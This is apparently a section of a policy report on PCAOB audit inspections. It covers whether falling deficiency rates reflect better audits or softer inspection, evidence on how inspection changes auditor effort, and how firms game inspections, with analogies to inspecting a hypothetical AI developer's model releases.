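### Detection and underlying quality

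Even if inspectors chose audits in the same way every year, the rate would reflect their behavior as well as the auditors'. Liu and Matsuno (2026), in *PCAOB Monitoring and Auditor Effort*, separate the two with a simple formula:

r = q × π

Here π is the probability that a deficiency exists, which depends on the auditor's effort. The regulator's detection intensity, q, is the probability that inspectors detect and report a deficiency if one exists. Their product, r, is the probability of a reported deficiency. The paper proposes a study of deterrence and has no estimates yet. Its unit of analysis is a whole audit firm, but the same arithmetic works for single audits.

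Suppose that 25% of the Big Four audits that inspectors reviewed in 2024 were deficient, and that inspectors reported 80% of the deficient ones. The reported rate would be 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.20, the actual figure for that year. There are then two simple ways to get to 8% in 2025:

- The auditors improved, so π fell to 0.10, and the inspectors were as strict as before (0.8 × 0.10 = 0.08).
- The audits were as bad as before, and q fell to 0.32 (0.32 × 0.25 = 0.08).

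A mixture, such as q = 0.5 and π = 0.16, would also produce the published rate. Readers can't tell these cases apart from the rate alone, even though investors are much safer than a year ago in the first case and only appear safer in the second.

The formula leaves out the possibility that inspectors fault sound audits, which is roughly what the profession accuses them of. Suppose only 10% of audits were deficient each year, and inspectors caught 80% of those. If they also wrongly faulted 13% of the sound audits in 2024, they would have reported a deficiency rate of about 20%. If they then became more lenient, as they should have, and faulted no sound audits in 2025, they would have reported 8%.

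### Did the Big Four get better?

The combined Big Four rate was 26% for both 2022 and 2023, before the two falls. Thomson Reuters gives the results for each of the six largest firms.

| Firm | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | 21% | 14% | 5% |
| Ernst & Young | 37% | 28% | 5% |
| KPMG | 26% | 20% | 13% |
| PricewaterhouseCoopers | 18% | 16% | 9% |
| **Big Four combined** | **26%** | **20%** | **8%** |
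| BDO | 86% | 60% | 34% |
| Grant Thornton | 54% | 48% | 33% |

CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026) puts the odds of a fall like the latest one in Ernst & Young's deficiency rate at 1 in 6,000 if nothing had changed, and at 1 in 14,000 for the Big Four together. The calculation treats the audits as random draws, which most weren't, but something almost certainly changed.

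The firms say they are doing better audits. Ernst & Young credits a $1 billion investment in technology and talent. In *Our commitment to audit quality*, its leaders D'Egidio and Link also cite a streamlined method and doing more of the work earlier in the year, and they expect to sustain the result in the 2026 inspection. The firms have an interest in giving this explanation, but deficiency rates at all six had already fallen in 2024, and the PCAOB published a staff study of that improvement at the time.

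The blog post raises more doubts about the improvement. If the trend since 2022 had continued, the Big Four's rate for 2025 would have been 17%, or 14% using the trend since 2023. Instead it fell to 8%, while the SEC was replacing most of the PCAOB's board and cutting its budget. This time the PCAOB published no study explaining the improvement. The report dates were also odd, running from May 21 to July 22 in 2026, with Ernst & Young's last, when all four reports had shared one date the year before. The post's suspicion is that one or more firms persuaded the board, or less probably the SEC, to remove findings, though it admits that this is speculation based on other speculation.

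The early results came before the new chairman took office in February 2026, which counts against that suspicion. In September 2025, George Botic, then the PCAOB's acting chair, said that preliminary data showed fewer Part I.A deficiencies than in 2024, according to Bloomberg Law's *Major Audit Flaws Drop in Early Inspections From US Regulator* (2025). A few days later, Ernst & Young forecast a rate below 10%, as Bloomberg Law's *EY Touts Audit Turnaround in Pending Inspection Results* (2025) reported.

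A rate below 10% means at most six deficient audits out of 64. If that forecast was sound, and the firm then persuaded the board to drop three findings, its rate would have been 9% without that, still far below 28%. The firm might already have been counting on winning some disputes when it made the forecast, but late intervention by the new board still probably doesn't explain most of the fall. But the early results don't rule out the possibility that inspectors under political pressure raised fewer problems during the 2025 fieldwork.

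The formula also offers a rough check on whether inspectors became more lenient. If they had become more lenient with everyone to the same degree, and audit quality hadn't changed, every group's rate would have fallen by the same proportion. The Big Four's 2025 rate was 40% of its 2024 level, but BDO's was 57% and Grant Thornton's 69%. *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (Bloomberg Tax, 2026) reports that the PCAOB found faults in 66% of audits of brokerage firms in 2025, down from more than 75%. Uniform leniency therefore doesn't fit well, although the BDO and Grant Thornton figures are uncertain because inspectors reviewed fewer than 30 audits at each. Either greater leniency towards the biggest firms or greater improvement at those firms would fit.

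Ernst & Young's longer record is a reason to be careful about treating the recent fall in deficiencies as a direct measure of better auditing. Accounting Today's *PCAOB dings EY, other big firms in new inspections* reports that 12 of the firm's 56 inspected audits (21%) were deficient in 2021 and 25 of 54 (46%) in 2022. By the same reasoning, that rise would probably mean the firm's audits got twice as bad in one year.

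In the rest of the world, by contrast, the share of inspected audits with findings has risen since 2022. IFIAR's *2025 Annual Survey of Inspection Findings* (2026) covers firms in the six largest global networks. Regulators in 52 jurisdictions reported at least one finding in 35% of the audits they inspected, up from 34% in the previous survey. Thomson Reuters' *Global audit regulators report slight rise in inspection findings in 2025 survey* gives the count as 292 of 836 audits and says that a finding means the auditor lacked enough evidence for its opinion, much as in Part I.A. The rate was 26% in 2022, down from 47% in 2014, according to Accounting Today.

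Since 2022 the international rate has risen from 26% to 35%, while the Big Four's American rate has fallen from 26% to 8%. The survey shows no sign of a worldwide improvement from new audit technology. But regulators choose and judge audits differently, and the American firms may have invested more, so the comparison doesn't establish that American inspectors became more lenient.

### What would settle it

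The best test would be to inspect some audits twice. A second team could review a random sample of the audits that passed in 2025, working to a fixed standard and without knowing the first team's result.

Re-reviewing audits that passed could help distinguish better auditing from softer inspection. If auditors improved (q = 0.8, π = 0.10), the formula gives a deficiency rate of about 2% among passed audits. If inspectors softened (q = 0.32, π = 0.25), the rate is about 18%. A second team that re-reviewed 60 passed audits and caught 80% of the deficient ones would find about one in the first case and about nine in the second. Re-reviewing passed audits from 2024 in the same way would show whether detection had changed. The second team would need to be independent of whatever pressure had affected the first, or it might be just as lenient.

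Existing draft reports and comment forms would also show whether anyone removed findings after the fieldwork, and the blog post urges audit committees and Congress to ask for them. They wouldn't show problems that inspectors noticed but never wrote up. A real improvement should also appear in the firms' internal inspections, provided the internal inspectors' standards held steady. Audit hours could show whether teams worked harder, although better technology might improve an audit while reducing the hours.

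The PCAOB would also have to disclose whether it changed how it judges risk. The share of audits it picked for risk stayed at about three-quarters, so a shift towards random selection can't explain the fall. But inspectors could have filled the 48 risk-based places with easier audits, which would lower π in the formula even if no one audited better.

### Severity grades

All these rates count each Part I.A audit once, however bad it was. In one of Deloitte's three such audits in 2025, the firm tested some of the client's controls over revenue but none over the accuracy of the contract dates those controls relied on. In one of PricewaterhouseCoopers' six, the firm didn't notice that the client had wrongly classed some convertible debt as long-term, and the client later restated its accounts.

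The PCAOB sorts the audits within Part I.A into those with an incorrect opinion, those with several deficiencies and those with one. This sorting can be misleading. In the convertible debt case, the accounts were materially wrong, but the PCAOB lists the audit under "multiple deficiencies" because the client discovered the error for reasons unrelated to the inspection.

A week after the latest results came out, the Center for Audit Quality reminded readers that PCAOB inspection reports are not meant as an overall verdict on a firm. In discussion slides that the PCAOB posted on August 24, 2026, its staff respond with severity grades that would replace Parts I.A, I.B and I.C of the reports.

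An inspected audit would get one of three grades. "Audit failure / not independent" means either that the firm lacked enough evidence to support its opinion and should do more work, or that it may not have been impartial. "Improvement required" means that the audit had significant deficiencies, but the rest of the evidence makes a serious error unlikely, so the firm needn't do more work to support its opinion. The third grade is for audits with minor problems or none. Some of today's Part I.A findings would move to the middle grade.

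For problems in a firm's quality control system, the staff would first combine a problem's impact with the likelihood that it could affect other audits or other parts of the system.

| Combined rating | Which problems get it |
|---|---|
| Severe | Impact and likelihood are both high |
| High | One is high and the other is moderate |
| Moderate | Both are moderate, or one is high and the other is low |
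| Low | Both are low, or one is low and the other is moderate |

In the staff's example, anything rated moderate or above is a deficiency. Its grade in the report would depend on whether it is severe and whether it is pervasive, meaning widespread in the firm. If Marlow Reed's bonus scheme led partners across the firm to skip warehouse visits, it would probably be both, and the grade would be "critical improvement(s) required". A deficiency that is only severe or only pervasive would get "improvement required". These grades would stay secret at first, like today's Part II criticisms.

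An AI regulator shouldn't copy the impact table unchanged, because it gives the same rating to a high-impact problem with low likelihood as to a low-impact problem with high likelihood. That may be tolerable in auditing, but at Brackwater, a weakness that creates a small chance of someone stealing a dangerous model would get the same rating as a form that staff nearly always fill in wrongly. The scale would need at least one more level of impact, for harms so large that even a low likelihood is serious.

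The staff would remove from the public reports breaches of standards that are less than significant and minor independence breaches that inspectors find. They would apparently also remove independence breaches that the firms find themselves, such as the 110 that Deloitte reported for 2025. But they would add some significant weaknesses in audit evidence that the reports currently omit.

Investors would learn more from grades than from a single count, but grades would also make leniency harder to see. Inspectors who wanted to please a firm could downgrade a finding from "audit failure" to "improvement required" without removing it. The new failure rate would also probably be lower than the old Part I.A rate, even if nothing else changed. The PCAOB could account for that drop by regrading a few years of old findings on the new scale before it publishes any comparison.

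### One deficient release out of six

The deficiency rate for each of the four biggest audit firms is based on at least 64 audits. An AI developer may have far fewer releases to inspect. Suppose an inspector reviews all six of Brackwater's major releases over a year and a half and finds that one, Heron, was released without enough evidence that it was safe. That one finding would give Brackwater a deficiency rate of 17%.

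The 95% confidence interval around that rate runs from about 0.4% to 64%. The inspector knows exactly how many of the six releases were deficient, so the interval describes uncertainty about Brackwater's underlying tendency to release models without enough evidence, which matters for the seventh release. One deficiency in six is consistent with a developer that gets this wrong once in 100 releases and with one that gets it wrong more than half the time. Even a developer with no deficiencies in six releases could have an underlying rate as high as 46%.

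Ranking developers on numbers like these would depend largely on chance. Suppose Brackwater and an equally careful rival each make six releases, and one of the 12 is deficient. The company that made it will rank second, with a deficiency rate of 17% against 0%.

Audit regulators already produce deficiency rates from small samples. *PCAOB inspection report* (Ellis, 2025) describes how Ernst & Young's Canadian firm lowered its rate from 50% to 25% in two years. Inspectors reviewed four audits each time, so the number of deficient audits fell from two to one.

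Sixty-four audits aren't really enough to rank the firms either. KPMG had eight deficient audits in 2025 and Deloitte had three. If the two firms were equally good and chance alone divided those 11 between them, the split would be at least this uneven about one time in five. That estimate doesn't account for inspectors picking most of the audits for risk, or for the two firms having different clients.

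An inspector should review every major AI release and publish the deficiencies it finds in each and how serious they are, but should not use the results to calculate a deficiency rate or rank developers. Pooling several years of releases would give a larger sample, but the early releases would be weak evidence about a company that had since changed its staff and methods.

Rates make more sense for the smaller decisions that a developer makes often. If Brackwater changes its safeguards several hundred times a year, an inspector could review 100 of the changes at random. Finding 10 deficient changes would suggest an underlying rate of roughly 5% to 18%, which is precise enough to detect a large deterioration. The inspector should also review some changes chosen for their higher risk, since these are likely to include the worst problems, but exclude them when calculating the rate.

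Inspectors' work is easier to check when a developer has few releases. A second team could re-read all six of Brackwater's release files, whereas the PCAOB would struggle to inspect hundreds of audits twice.

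## Whether inspection makes firms do better work

Suppose PCAOB inspectors fault Marlow Reed for visiting only one of Tilden's six warehouses. Next year the audit team might visit all six, correcting the work that the inspectors reviewed. The firm might also visit more warehouses for its other retail clients, a spillover to work that nobody inspected. Some firms may already have visited enough warehouses because they knew inspectors could come, which is deterrence. And a firm that can't or won't do the work might stop auditing listed companies, leaving its clients to better auditors.

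Researchers have found some evidence of all four effects, but measuring them in the United States is hard. Every American firm that audits listed companies is subject to inspection, so there is no obvious comparison group, and the Sarbanes-Oxley Act changed many other rules around the time inspections began. The more convincing studies either use confidential data on which audits the inspectors chose, or compare firms that became subject to inspection at different times, faced it to different degrees, or did not face it at all.

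### After a finding

*The impact of the PCAOB individual engagement inspection process* (Aobdia, 2018) provides the most detailed evidence. Aobdia worked at the PCAOB for two years and had access to its confidential inspection data for 2003 to 2013. For the eight largest firms, the data also included the hours each audit team worked from 2008 to 2013, broken down by seniority.

Kellogg Insight's *Audit Regulations Meant to Curb Accounting Scandals Are Working, Mostly* (2018) reports that in the year after a Part I finding, the audit team's hours on that client rose by 9% compared with audits that the PCAOB had not inspected. Partners' hours rose by 20%. If Marlow Reed had spent 2,000 hours on Tilden, 100 of them by partners, it would now spend about 180 more, 20 of them by partners. Two years after the finding, the clients also had fewer restatements.

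Some firms had argued that the PCAOB's findings concerned minor documentation gaps or differences of judgement. Aobdia thinks the partners' hours are evidence against this, since a firm wouldn't need its most senior people to fix paperwork. That is reasonable, but a partner could also spend 20 hours making sure the file would pass another inspection. The fall in restatements is better evidence that the audits improved. Quality rose most when the firm had also received a Part II criticism, perhaps because fixing a firm-wide problem helps every audit.

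### After a pass

Inspectors reported no findings in 72% of the audits they inspected. For the clients in these audits, the quality of the accounts fell the year after the inspection, and audit hours fell two years after it.

Kellogg Insight reports two explanations from Aobdia for why audit teams cut their hours and quality after a pass. The PCAOB is less likely to pick the same audit again the next year, so the team can relax. The team may also conclude that it was doing more than the inspectors require. Clients tend to see the Big Four as one tier and everyone else as another, so a firm earns little by being slightly better than others in its tier, and the most profitable audit is one that only just meets the standard. Firms that specialized in the client's industry did not cut their hours or quality after a pass. Their clients expect better work, so these firms have a reason to exceed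 the inspectors' standard.

Quality fell before hours did, so the drop in hours can't be the whole cause. Perhaps teams became less careful before anyone cut their budgets.

Some of the pattern could also be regression to the mean, though that probably isn't the main explanation. An audit that inspectors fault may have been done in an unusually bad year, and one that passes in an unusually good year, so the quality of both would tend to move back towards normal even without an inspection. But this would probably affect industry specialists too, and it doesn't explain why a finding on one client was followed by more work on others.

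Audit firms' own inspections have a similar effect. *The Effect of Audit Firm Internal Inspections on Auditor Effort* found that teams worked harder in the year of an internal inspection. They returned to their earlier level of effort after a favorable rating and increased their effort after an unfavorable one. The favorable rating seems to have ended a temporary increase in effort without making teams work less than they did before the inspection.

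The fall after a pass matters because passes are common. Of every 100 inspected audits in Aobdia's data, about 28 had a finding. If the audits were all the same size and hours rose 9% on each of those 28, a drop of more than 3.5% on each of the other 72 would reduce the total hours worked.

Aobdia believes that the net effect of inspection is positive, partly because few engagements are inspected and passed. The PCAOB inspected about 50 of the roughly 1,000 audits that each of the largest firms did in a year. Findings affected only about 14 audits per firm, so their direct benefit is also limited. Most of the value of inspection therefore has to come from its effect on the roughly 950 audits that the PCAOB didn't inspect.

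The effect of a pass matters more when most audits pass. In 2025, 92% of the Big Four audits that American inspectors reviewed passed. CLS Blue Sky Blog asks whether relaxed oversight would undermine the pressure to improve. If teams still relax after a pass, as they did from 2003 to 2013, even deserved passes would weaken that pressure. Undeserved passes would be worse, because the team's work would already be of lower quality when it relaxed.

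### Spillover to other audits

Aobdia found that firms also spent more hours on uninspected audits if the same partner, or another team in the same office, had received a finding. This spillover could easily add more hours than the direct correction. Suppose each of a firm's 14 findings adds 9% to the hours of one audit and 1% to the hours of 20 others. The direct effect then adds the hours of about 1.3 audits, and the spillover adds the hours of 2.8.

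In *Do PCAOB Inspections Improve the Quality of Internal Control Audits?*, DeFond and Lennox (2015) looked for effects across whole firms by studying auditors' opinions on their clients' internal controls. An adverse opinion means the auditor found a serious weakness in those controls. Between 2005 and 2010, the share of Big Four clients with an adverse opinion fell from 10.0% to 1.9%.

Adverse opinions might have become rarer because companies fixed their controls, or because auditors stopped looking hard. The second explanation seems at least partly right, because adverse opinions also fell, from 19.9% to 3.8%, among companies whose accounts later proved materially wrong, and something had clearly gone wrong with those companies' controls.

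In 2010, the PCAOB told its inspectors to concentrate on audits of internal controls. The average share of inspected Big Four audits with a deficiency in this work rose from 4% that year to 33% in 2013. DeFond and Lennox studied 13,933 opinions on internal controls, for financial years 2010 to 2013, to see whether audit firms with more of these deficiencies issued more adverse opinions after their inspection reports came out. They accounted for lasting differences between firms and for changes that affected all firms in the same year.

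The predicted chance of an adverse opinion rose with the firm's deficiency rate for internal control work, from 2.0% when that rate was near the bottom of the range (2.7%) to 5.2% when it was near the top (38.5%). Deficiencies in other kinds of audit work had no significant effect. This suggests that firms responded specifically to criticism of their internal control work.

DeFond and Lennox give several reasons to doubt that audit firms issued more adverse opinions just to please the inspectors. Inspectors criticized inadequate testing, but never criticized a firm for failing to issue an adverse opinion. Firms that issued more adverse opinions before an inspection didn't get better results in it. Companies with misstated accounts were among those that became more likely to receive an adverse opinion, so the extra opinions weren't just going to companies with sound controls.

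The study's large number of opinions makes it look more precise than it is, because 94% of them came from eight audit firms, each with only four inspection reports. Even after the improvement, the Big Four in 2013 gave clean opinions on internal controls to 91% of the clients whose accounts turned out to be materially wrong.

Two studies of foreign audit firms offer a cleaner test of spillover. In 2005, the PCAOB began inspecting foreign firms that audit companies registered with the SEC. These firms also audit many companies with no ties to American markets, and the PCAOB has no authority over those audits. If those audits improve after an inspection, the cause can't be fear that inspectors will check them.

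*Does the PCAOB international inspection program improve audit quality* (Fung, Raman and Zhu, 2017) studied such companies in 55 countries. Audit quality improved after the PCAOB first inspected the companies' auditors, by more than the threat of inspection could explain. *Real Effects of Financial Reporting Quality and Credibility* (Shroff) compared such companies with a control group of similar ones. The companies' reporting improved after the inspection, and investors' trust in it rose later. That order makes sense if the audit firms changed their methods first and outsiders learned about it afterwards.

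Some spillovers from inspection, such as helping companies reduce their tax bills, were presumably not among Congress's reasons for creating the PCAOB. *Spillover Effects of Auditor Regulation* found that clients' tax planning became more effective after their auditor's first year of exposure to PCAOB inspection. It suggests that auditors paid more attention to tax because inspectors did, and passed on what they had learned to their clients.

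### Deterrence before any inspection

Deterrence is harder to observe because it consists of bad audits that never happened. The PCAOB is supposed to inspect every auditor of a company registered with the SEC, but some foreign governments don't let it inspect firms in their countries. *Does PCAOB inspection access improve audit quality?* (Lamoreaux, 2016) compares auditors that the PCAOB could inspect with auditors that it couldn't.

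Before the inspection regime began, the two groups showed no observable difference. Afterwards, auditors that the PCAOB could inspect more often warned that clients might not survive, more often reported serious weaknesses in internal controls, and had clients who managed their earnings less. The warnings are a doubtful sign of quality, given Aobdia's results on them, but the other two measures also suggest better audits. The difference appeared whether or not the country had its own audit regulator.

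This reflects both deterrence and the effects of actual inspections, because the PCAOB had already inspected some of the firms it could inspect. Fung and colleagues' result suggests that inspections have an effect beyond deterrence. A regulator that relied on the threat of inspection but rarely inspected anyone would probably lose some of the benefit.

How often firms are inspected seems to matter too. *The Unintended Consequences of the Frequency of PCAOB Inspection* (Tanyi and Litt, 2017) compared firms with more than 100 clients, which are inspected every year, with smaller firms, which are inspected every three years. It left out the Big Four. From 2000 to 2003, before inspections could have had much effect, the two groups' clients misstated their accounts at similar rates and paid similar fees. From 2004 to 2011, clients of the firms inspected yearly were significantly less likely to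 misstate their accounts. They were also less likely to only just meet analysts' profit forecasts, which can be a sign that managers have adjusted the figures.

Firms with more than 100 clients differ from smaller ones in other ways and might have improved faster anyway. Tanyi and Litt therefore also looked at firms that moved from inspection every three years to every year, and found that those firms' clients' reporting improved after the move. This is better evidence, although a firm growing past 100 clients may also be hiring better staff.

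DeFond and Lennox describe work by Gipper, Leuz and Maffett on the general effect of introducing inspections, which used the fact that the PCAOB began inspecting most American firms before most foreign ones. After the PCAOB had inspected a company's auditor, the company's share price reacted more strongly to news about its earnings. Investors apparently trusted the figures more. That is a benefit of inspection if the figures had become more reliable, but we can't tell from share prices alone whether they had.

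*Establishment of National Public Audit Oversight Boards* (Carson, Lamoreaux and colleagues, 2025) covers many countries from 2000 to 2019. According to a summary in Amsterdam Business School's *Auditing the auditors*, audit quality rose after countries set up public oversight boards, and some evidence suggested that the effect depended on the boards' design, including whether they could enforce the rules. The study is less convincing than Lamoreaux's comparison of auditors within and beyond the PCAOB's reach, because many countries reformed other parts of company law in the same years.

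### Static and dynamic deterrence

A firm may fear inspection for two reasons. A finding this year would embarrass the firm and could lead to sanctions. It could also make the regulator inspect the firm more closely next year. Liu and Matsuno call the incentive to avoid the immediate consequences "static deterrence" and the incentive to avoid heavier scrutiny later "dynamic deterrence".

In their model, a firm chooses high or low effort in each period. High effort is costly but makes a deficiency less likely. The regulator detects and reports any deficiency with probability q₀ if the firm's last inspection was clean, and with a higher probability, q₁, if it wasn't. In a version with two periods, the extra incentive to work hard in the first period is:

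δ × q₀ × (π₀ − π₁) × (V₀ − V₁)

Here δ is the weight the firm gives to the future. π₀ and π₁ are the chances of a deficiency with low and high effort. V₀ − V₁ is how much better off the firm is if it enters the second period with a clean record instead of a bad one. If the regulator treats all firms alike, a clean record has no benefit and the term is zero. The term grows if firms care more about the future, if effort does more to prevent deficiencies, or if the regulator treats firms with bad records more harshly.

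Their proposal has no estimates from real audits yet, but it includes a simulation with made-up values, in which high effort cuts the chance of a deficiency from 60% to 20%. The totals below cover two periods, with the second counting for 95% as much as the first.

| | Same scrutiny for all firms | More scrutiny after a finding |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of reporting a deficiency, clean record | 27% | 23% |
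| Chance of reporting a deficiency, bad record | 27% | 90% |
| Total scrutiny | 0.526 | 0.511 |
| Total effort | 0.837 | 0.846 |
| Total reported deficiencies | 0.225 | 0.215 |

The policy that responds to a firm's record gets slightly more effort from firms with slightly less scrutiny. Based on the effort totals, actual deficiencies fall by only about 0.4%. Reported deficiencies fall by about 4%, mostly because the regulator detects a smaller share of the deficiencies at firms with clean records. The gain could be much larger with other values, but finding out would require real data.

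The model also helps explain how passing an inspection could have both good and bad effects. The prospect of lighter scrutiny gives firms a reason to work hard before the inspection. Once a firm has passed, the lighter scrutiny gives it less reason to work hard, unless it still has a clean record to protect. In the simulation's last period, when firms have no future to consider, those with a clean record choose high effort 42% of the time, compared with 55% for those with a bad record.

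There is some evidence that firms learn from what happens to others. Lamoreaux, Mowchan and Zhang, cited by Liu and Matsuno, found that offices of large audit firms did better audits after the PCAOB took enforcement action against another office of the same firm. Offices of small firms reacted when the PCAOB took action against a local competitor.

### Exits, unwanted clients and fees

Inspection can raise the average quality of audits without making any firm better, if the worst firms leave. Liu and Matsuno, reviewing earlier research, report that this happened in the United States, where inspections prompted lower-quality auditors to quit the market. They cite a 2011 paper by DeFond and Lennox on small audit firms. Clients don't seem to have forced these firms out in response to bad inspection reports, since Lennox and Pittman found no significant loss of market share after an unfavorable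 report. The weak firms more likely decided that being inspected, or improving enough to pass, wasn't worth the trouble.

Firms can also stay in the market but drop difficult clients. In Aobdia's data, a large firm was more likely to part with a client after an inspection finding on that client's audit. Some clients left because they wanted better service, while firms dropped others that were hard to audit, for example because they withheld information. Tanyi and Litt found that, once inspections began, the small and midsize firms inspected yearly became more likely than the others to drop risky clients and take on safer ones.

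This is good for the firms' records but may not help investors, because the risky companies still need an auditor. Some of them probably ended up with firms that the PCAOB inspects less often. Part of the difference between firms inspected every year and those inspected every three years could therefore come from easier clients. Tanyi and Litt's results held up when they matched similar companies in the two groups, so easier clients are unlikely to explain all of the difference.

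Better audits cost more. Tanyi and Litt found that after 2003, clients of firms with yearly inspections paid significantly higher fees than clients of other firms. DeFond and Lennox also found that fees rose after inspection reports with more internal control deficiencies, but the rise was statistically significant only at firms with yearly inspections. They suggest that clients of smaller firms care less about audit quality and won't pay for extra work. Higher fees are some evidence that firms did more work, but shareholders ultimately pay them, so a rise in quality doesn't show that it was worth the price.

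### Where researchers found little

Not all studies find that inspection improves firms' work. Tanyi and Litt found that financial reporting by clients of the firms inspected every three years improved only marginally after inspections began. DeFond and Lennox describe a study by Gramling and colleagues of smaller firms that inspectors had criticized for how they assessed whether clients would survive. The firms' later warnings that clients might not survive did not change significantly, but inspectors made this criticism so rarely that an effect would have been hard to detect.

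Auditors have been sceptical. In interviews by Johnson and colleagues, which DeFond and Lennox also cite, they said that adverse findings reflected differences in professional judgement. Inspectors were more positive when Hanlon and Shroff (2022) surveyed 170 of them in 20 countries for *Insights into auditor public oversight boards*. A large majority believed that auditors frequently changed their procedures and quality control systems in response to feedback, although some thought auditors cared more about keeping fees low than raising quality. Both groups have an interest in their answers, so the changes in hours and restatements deserve more weight.

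Löhlein reviewed 47 studies of peer review and PCAOB inspection and concluded that both are associated with better audits, but that the research conflicts on many points. Since then, the comparisons with foreign firms and Aobdia's confidential data have strengthened the case for inspection. Inspection now seems likely to improve audits on average. The size of the improvement is much less certain, because most of the studies measure quality by rough signs such as restatements and unusual earnings.

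### What would carry over to AI developers

Marlow Reed audits Tilden every year, so a team that skipped a warehouse one year can visit it the next. Brackwater will release Heron only once. If inspectors find that Brackwater tested the wrong version, the finding helps with later releases only if the company changes how it tests them. Inspectors who want to improve an AI developer's later work therefore need to find problems in procedures that the company will use again, since a correct finding about a quirk of Heron might not help with the next model.

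Spillover is valuable in auditing because it can improve hundreds of audits that inspectors don't review. If an inspector reviews all of Brackwater's major releases, spillover has no other major releases to improve, but Brackwater also makes many smaller decisions, such as whether to dismiss a warning or let engineers use an untested model. A finding on Heron could make managers more careful about these decisions. Aobdia's evidence is about audits that shared a partner or an office, so the finding might not affect a Brackwater team that works under different managers.

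Deterrence requires a company to expect an inspection and to mind the result, but it doesn't require many similar pieces of work. An AI inspector could have an advantage here, because a large firm's audit has roughly a 5% chance of being inspected in a given year, while every major AI release could be inspected. Brackwater would know that someone would compare the date of the test with the date of the last training run.

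Dynamic deterrence may be weaker. An inspector who already reviews every release can still punish a bad record by examining the next release more deeply, but this deters Brackwater only if it cares about next year. A company that thinks its next model will decide who wins the market puts little weight on the future (a low δ), and might accept years of extra scrutiny in exchange for a launch this month.

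Exit would work badly for frontier developers, because it improves an industry only if better firms can take over the work, and few other developers could. Evaluators such as Linden could exit more easily, but Brackwater might then have only one or two to choose from. Tanyi and Litt's result about risky clients also suggests a problem for layered inspection. If the state inspected large evaluators every year and small ones every three years, a developer with something to hide would have a good reason to hire a small one.

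The most worrying audit evidence for AI concerns how firms respond to passing an inspection. Suppose Brackwater tests its next model, Osprey, on three different simulated power grids, and inspectors find no deficiency. A product manager asks whether one grid would have been enough. Nobody knows, because AI has no settled standard for such tests, so Brackwater uses two grids for the following model and one for the model after that. Each pass makes the next cut easier to defend. Even if Brackwater kept all three tests, they might be too few for a more capable model.

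If inspectors review every release, passing doesn't make the next inspection less likely, which removes one of Aobdia's two reasons for relaxing after a pass. The other remains, because Brackwater would still learn how much work the inspectors accept. Auditors who specialize in an industry kept up their standards because clients expected it, but many of the people a dangerous model could hurt aren't Brackwater's customers. The head of safety would therefore have to defend the extra tests inside the company, and a PCAOB-style report, which lists only failures, would be little help.

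## How firms prepare for, game and resist inspection

Marlow Reed knows that PCAOB inspectors may ask for its Tilden audit file next spring. It could reread last year's findings and plan a better stock count. It could assign its best manager to Tilden and leave a quieter client with a weaker one. It could also add 40 pages to the file about work it has already done, coach the team to give short, safe answers, or record a warehouse visit that never happened.

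All of these responses would probably improve the firm's inspection results. The regulator wants the better stock count, and the invented visit is fraud. The responses in between are mostly lawful, but an inspector may struggle to tell them from real improvement.

### Telling improvement from display

One useful test is to compare work the firm expected inspectors to see with similar work it didn't. Marlow Reed's audits of clients that inspectors rarely pick should have improved if the firm has become better at counting stock, but not if it has only moved its best people to the audits inspectors are likely to pick.

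This comparison won't detect a firm that pads every file equally, so the regulator also needs to check whether the extra work makes the auditor more likely to find an error. Visiting another warehouse does, but a memo explaining why one warehouse was enough probably doesn't, although writing it might make someone realize that the auditor should have visited more.

Some of the evidence on spillover passes this test. Foreign audit firms improved their audits of companies with no ties to American markets, and PCAOB inspectors had no authority to examine those audits.

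The Big Four's 2025 results, which CLS Blue Sky Blog describes as possibly too good to be true, are harder to judge. The deficiency rate fell from 8% to 2% even among audits that inspectors had not picked for risk, most of which they chose at random. Firms can't predict random choices, so this counts against the idea that they only took more care over the audits they expected to be inspected. But the numbers are small, and more lenient inspections could also explain the fall.

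### Working hardest where inspectors will look

Many partners try to guess which of their audits inspectors will choose. *Investigating the effects of post-audit review salience on auditor judgments*, a University of Alabama dissertation, cites a 2009 study by Stefaniak and Houston in which 62% of audit partners could anticipate or tried to anticipate the PCAOB's choices. The figure was 63% for their own firm's internal inspections.

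Aobdia and Petacchi used confidential PCAOB data to study internal inspections at the largest audit firms. Their working paper, *Do Audit Firms' Internal Inspection Programs Have Teeth?*, reports that partners could predict when the firm would inspect them and which of their audits it would choose. The team, including the partner who reviews the audit's quality, concentrated its effort on that audit. The published version, *The Effect of Audit Firm Internal Inspections on Auditor Effort*, reports that the extra effort made a favorable rating more likely, and that the team reduced its effort after getting one.

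Not all of this was for show, because there was some evidence that the clients' accounts were better in the inspection year. But the firm was inspecting an unusually careful audit and might have mistaken it for a normal one. QC 1000 requires some unpredictability in firms' own inspections, and these results suggest that the requirement is sensible.

The quality of the inspections also mattered, since poor ones can apparently make people work harder without improving their work. Auditors did more work after an unfavorable rating, but this improved the client's accounts only if the PCAOB had not found the firm's internal inspection programme deficient. According to *Do Audit Firms' Internal Inspection Programs Have Teeth?*, the extra effort under deficient programmes probably went into excessive documentation.

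If auditors concentrate on the audits most likely to be inspected, their other audits might also suffer. Bhaskar tested this in an experiment with 105 undergraduates, published in 2020 as *How do Risk-Based Inspections Impact Auditor Behavior?* The students acted as auditors for 20 rounds, though the instructions called them "verifiers" of "assets". In each round they had two clients, one with a 20% chance of having wrong accounts and one with a 40% chance. They could divide up to six units of effort between the two clients. Effort cost money but made them more likely to spot wrong accounts.

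About half of the students also faced inspections. Each round had a 50% chance of an inspection. It fell on the riskier client 95% of the time and usually led to a fine for anything less than maximum effort. At the end, the experimenter read out everyone's fines to the group.

Sometimes a student got a warning that a client's accounts were probably wrong. Reporting the problem cost 500 units of the game's currency, because clients dislike bad news. A student who ignored the warning and gave a clean report risked a penalty of 6,000. The warning was right 90% of the time, and half of the incorrect clean reports were discovered, so ignoring it cost 0.9 × 0.5 × 6,000 = 2,700 on average. Ignoring a warning was therefore a mistake, with or without inspections.

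| | No inspections | Inspections |
|---|---|---|
| Average effort on the riskier client | 2.57 | 3.38 |
| Average effort on the safer client | 2.41 | 2.27 |
| Warnings ignored, riskier client | 10.3% | 6.0% |
| Warnings ignored, safer client | 8.8% | 14.2% |

Students who faced inspections put about a third more effort into the riskier client. Their effort on the safer client did not change significantly, but they made worse decisions about it. Bhaskar's explanation is that worrying about inspections narrows people's attention to whatever the inspector is likely to look at.

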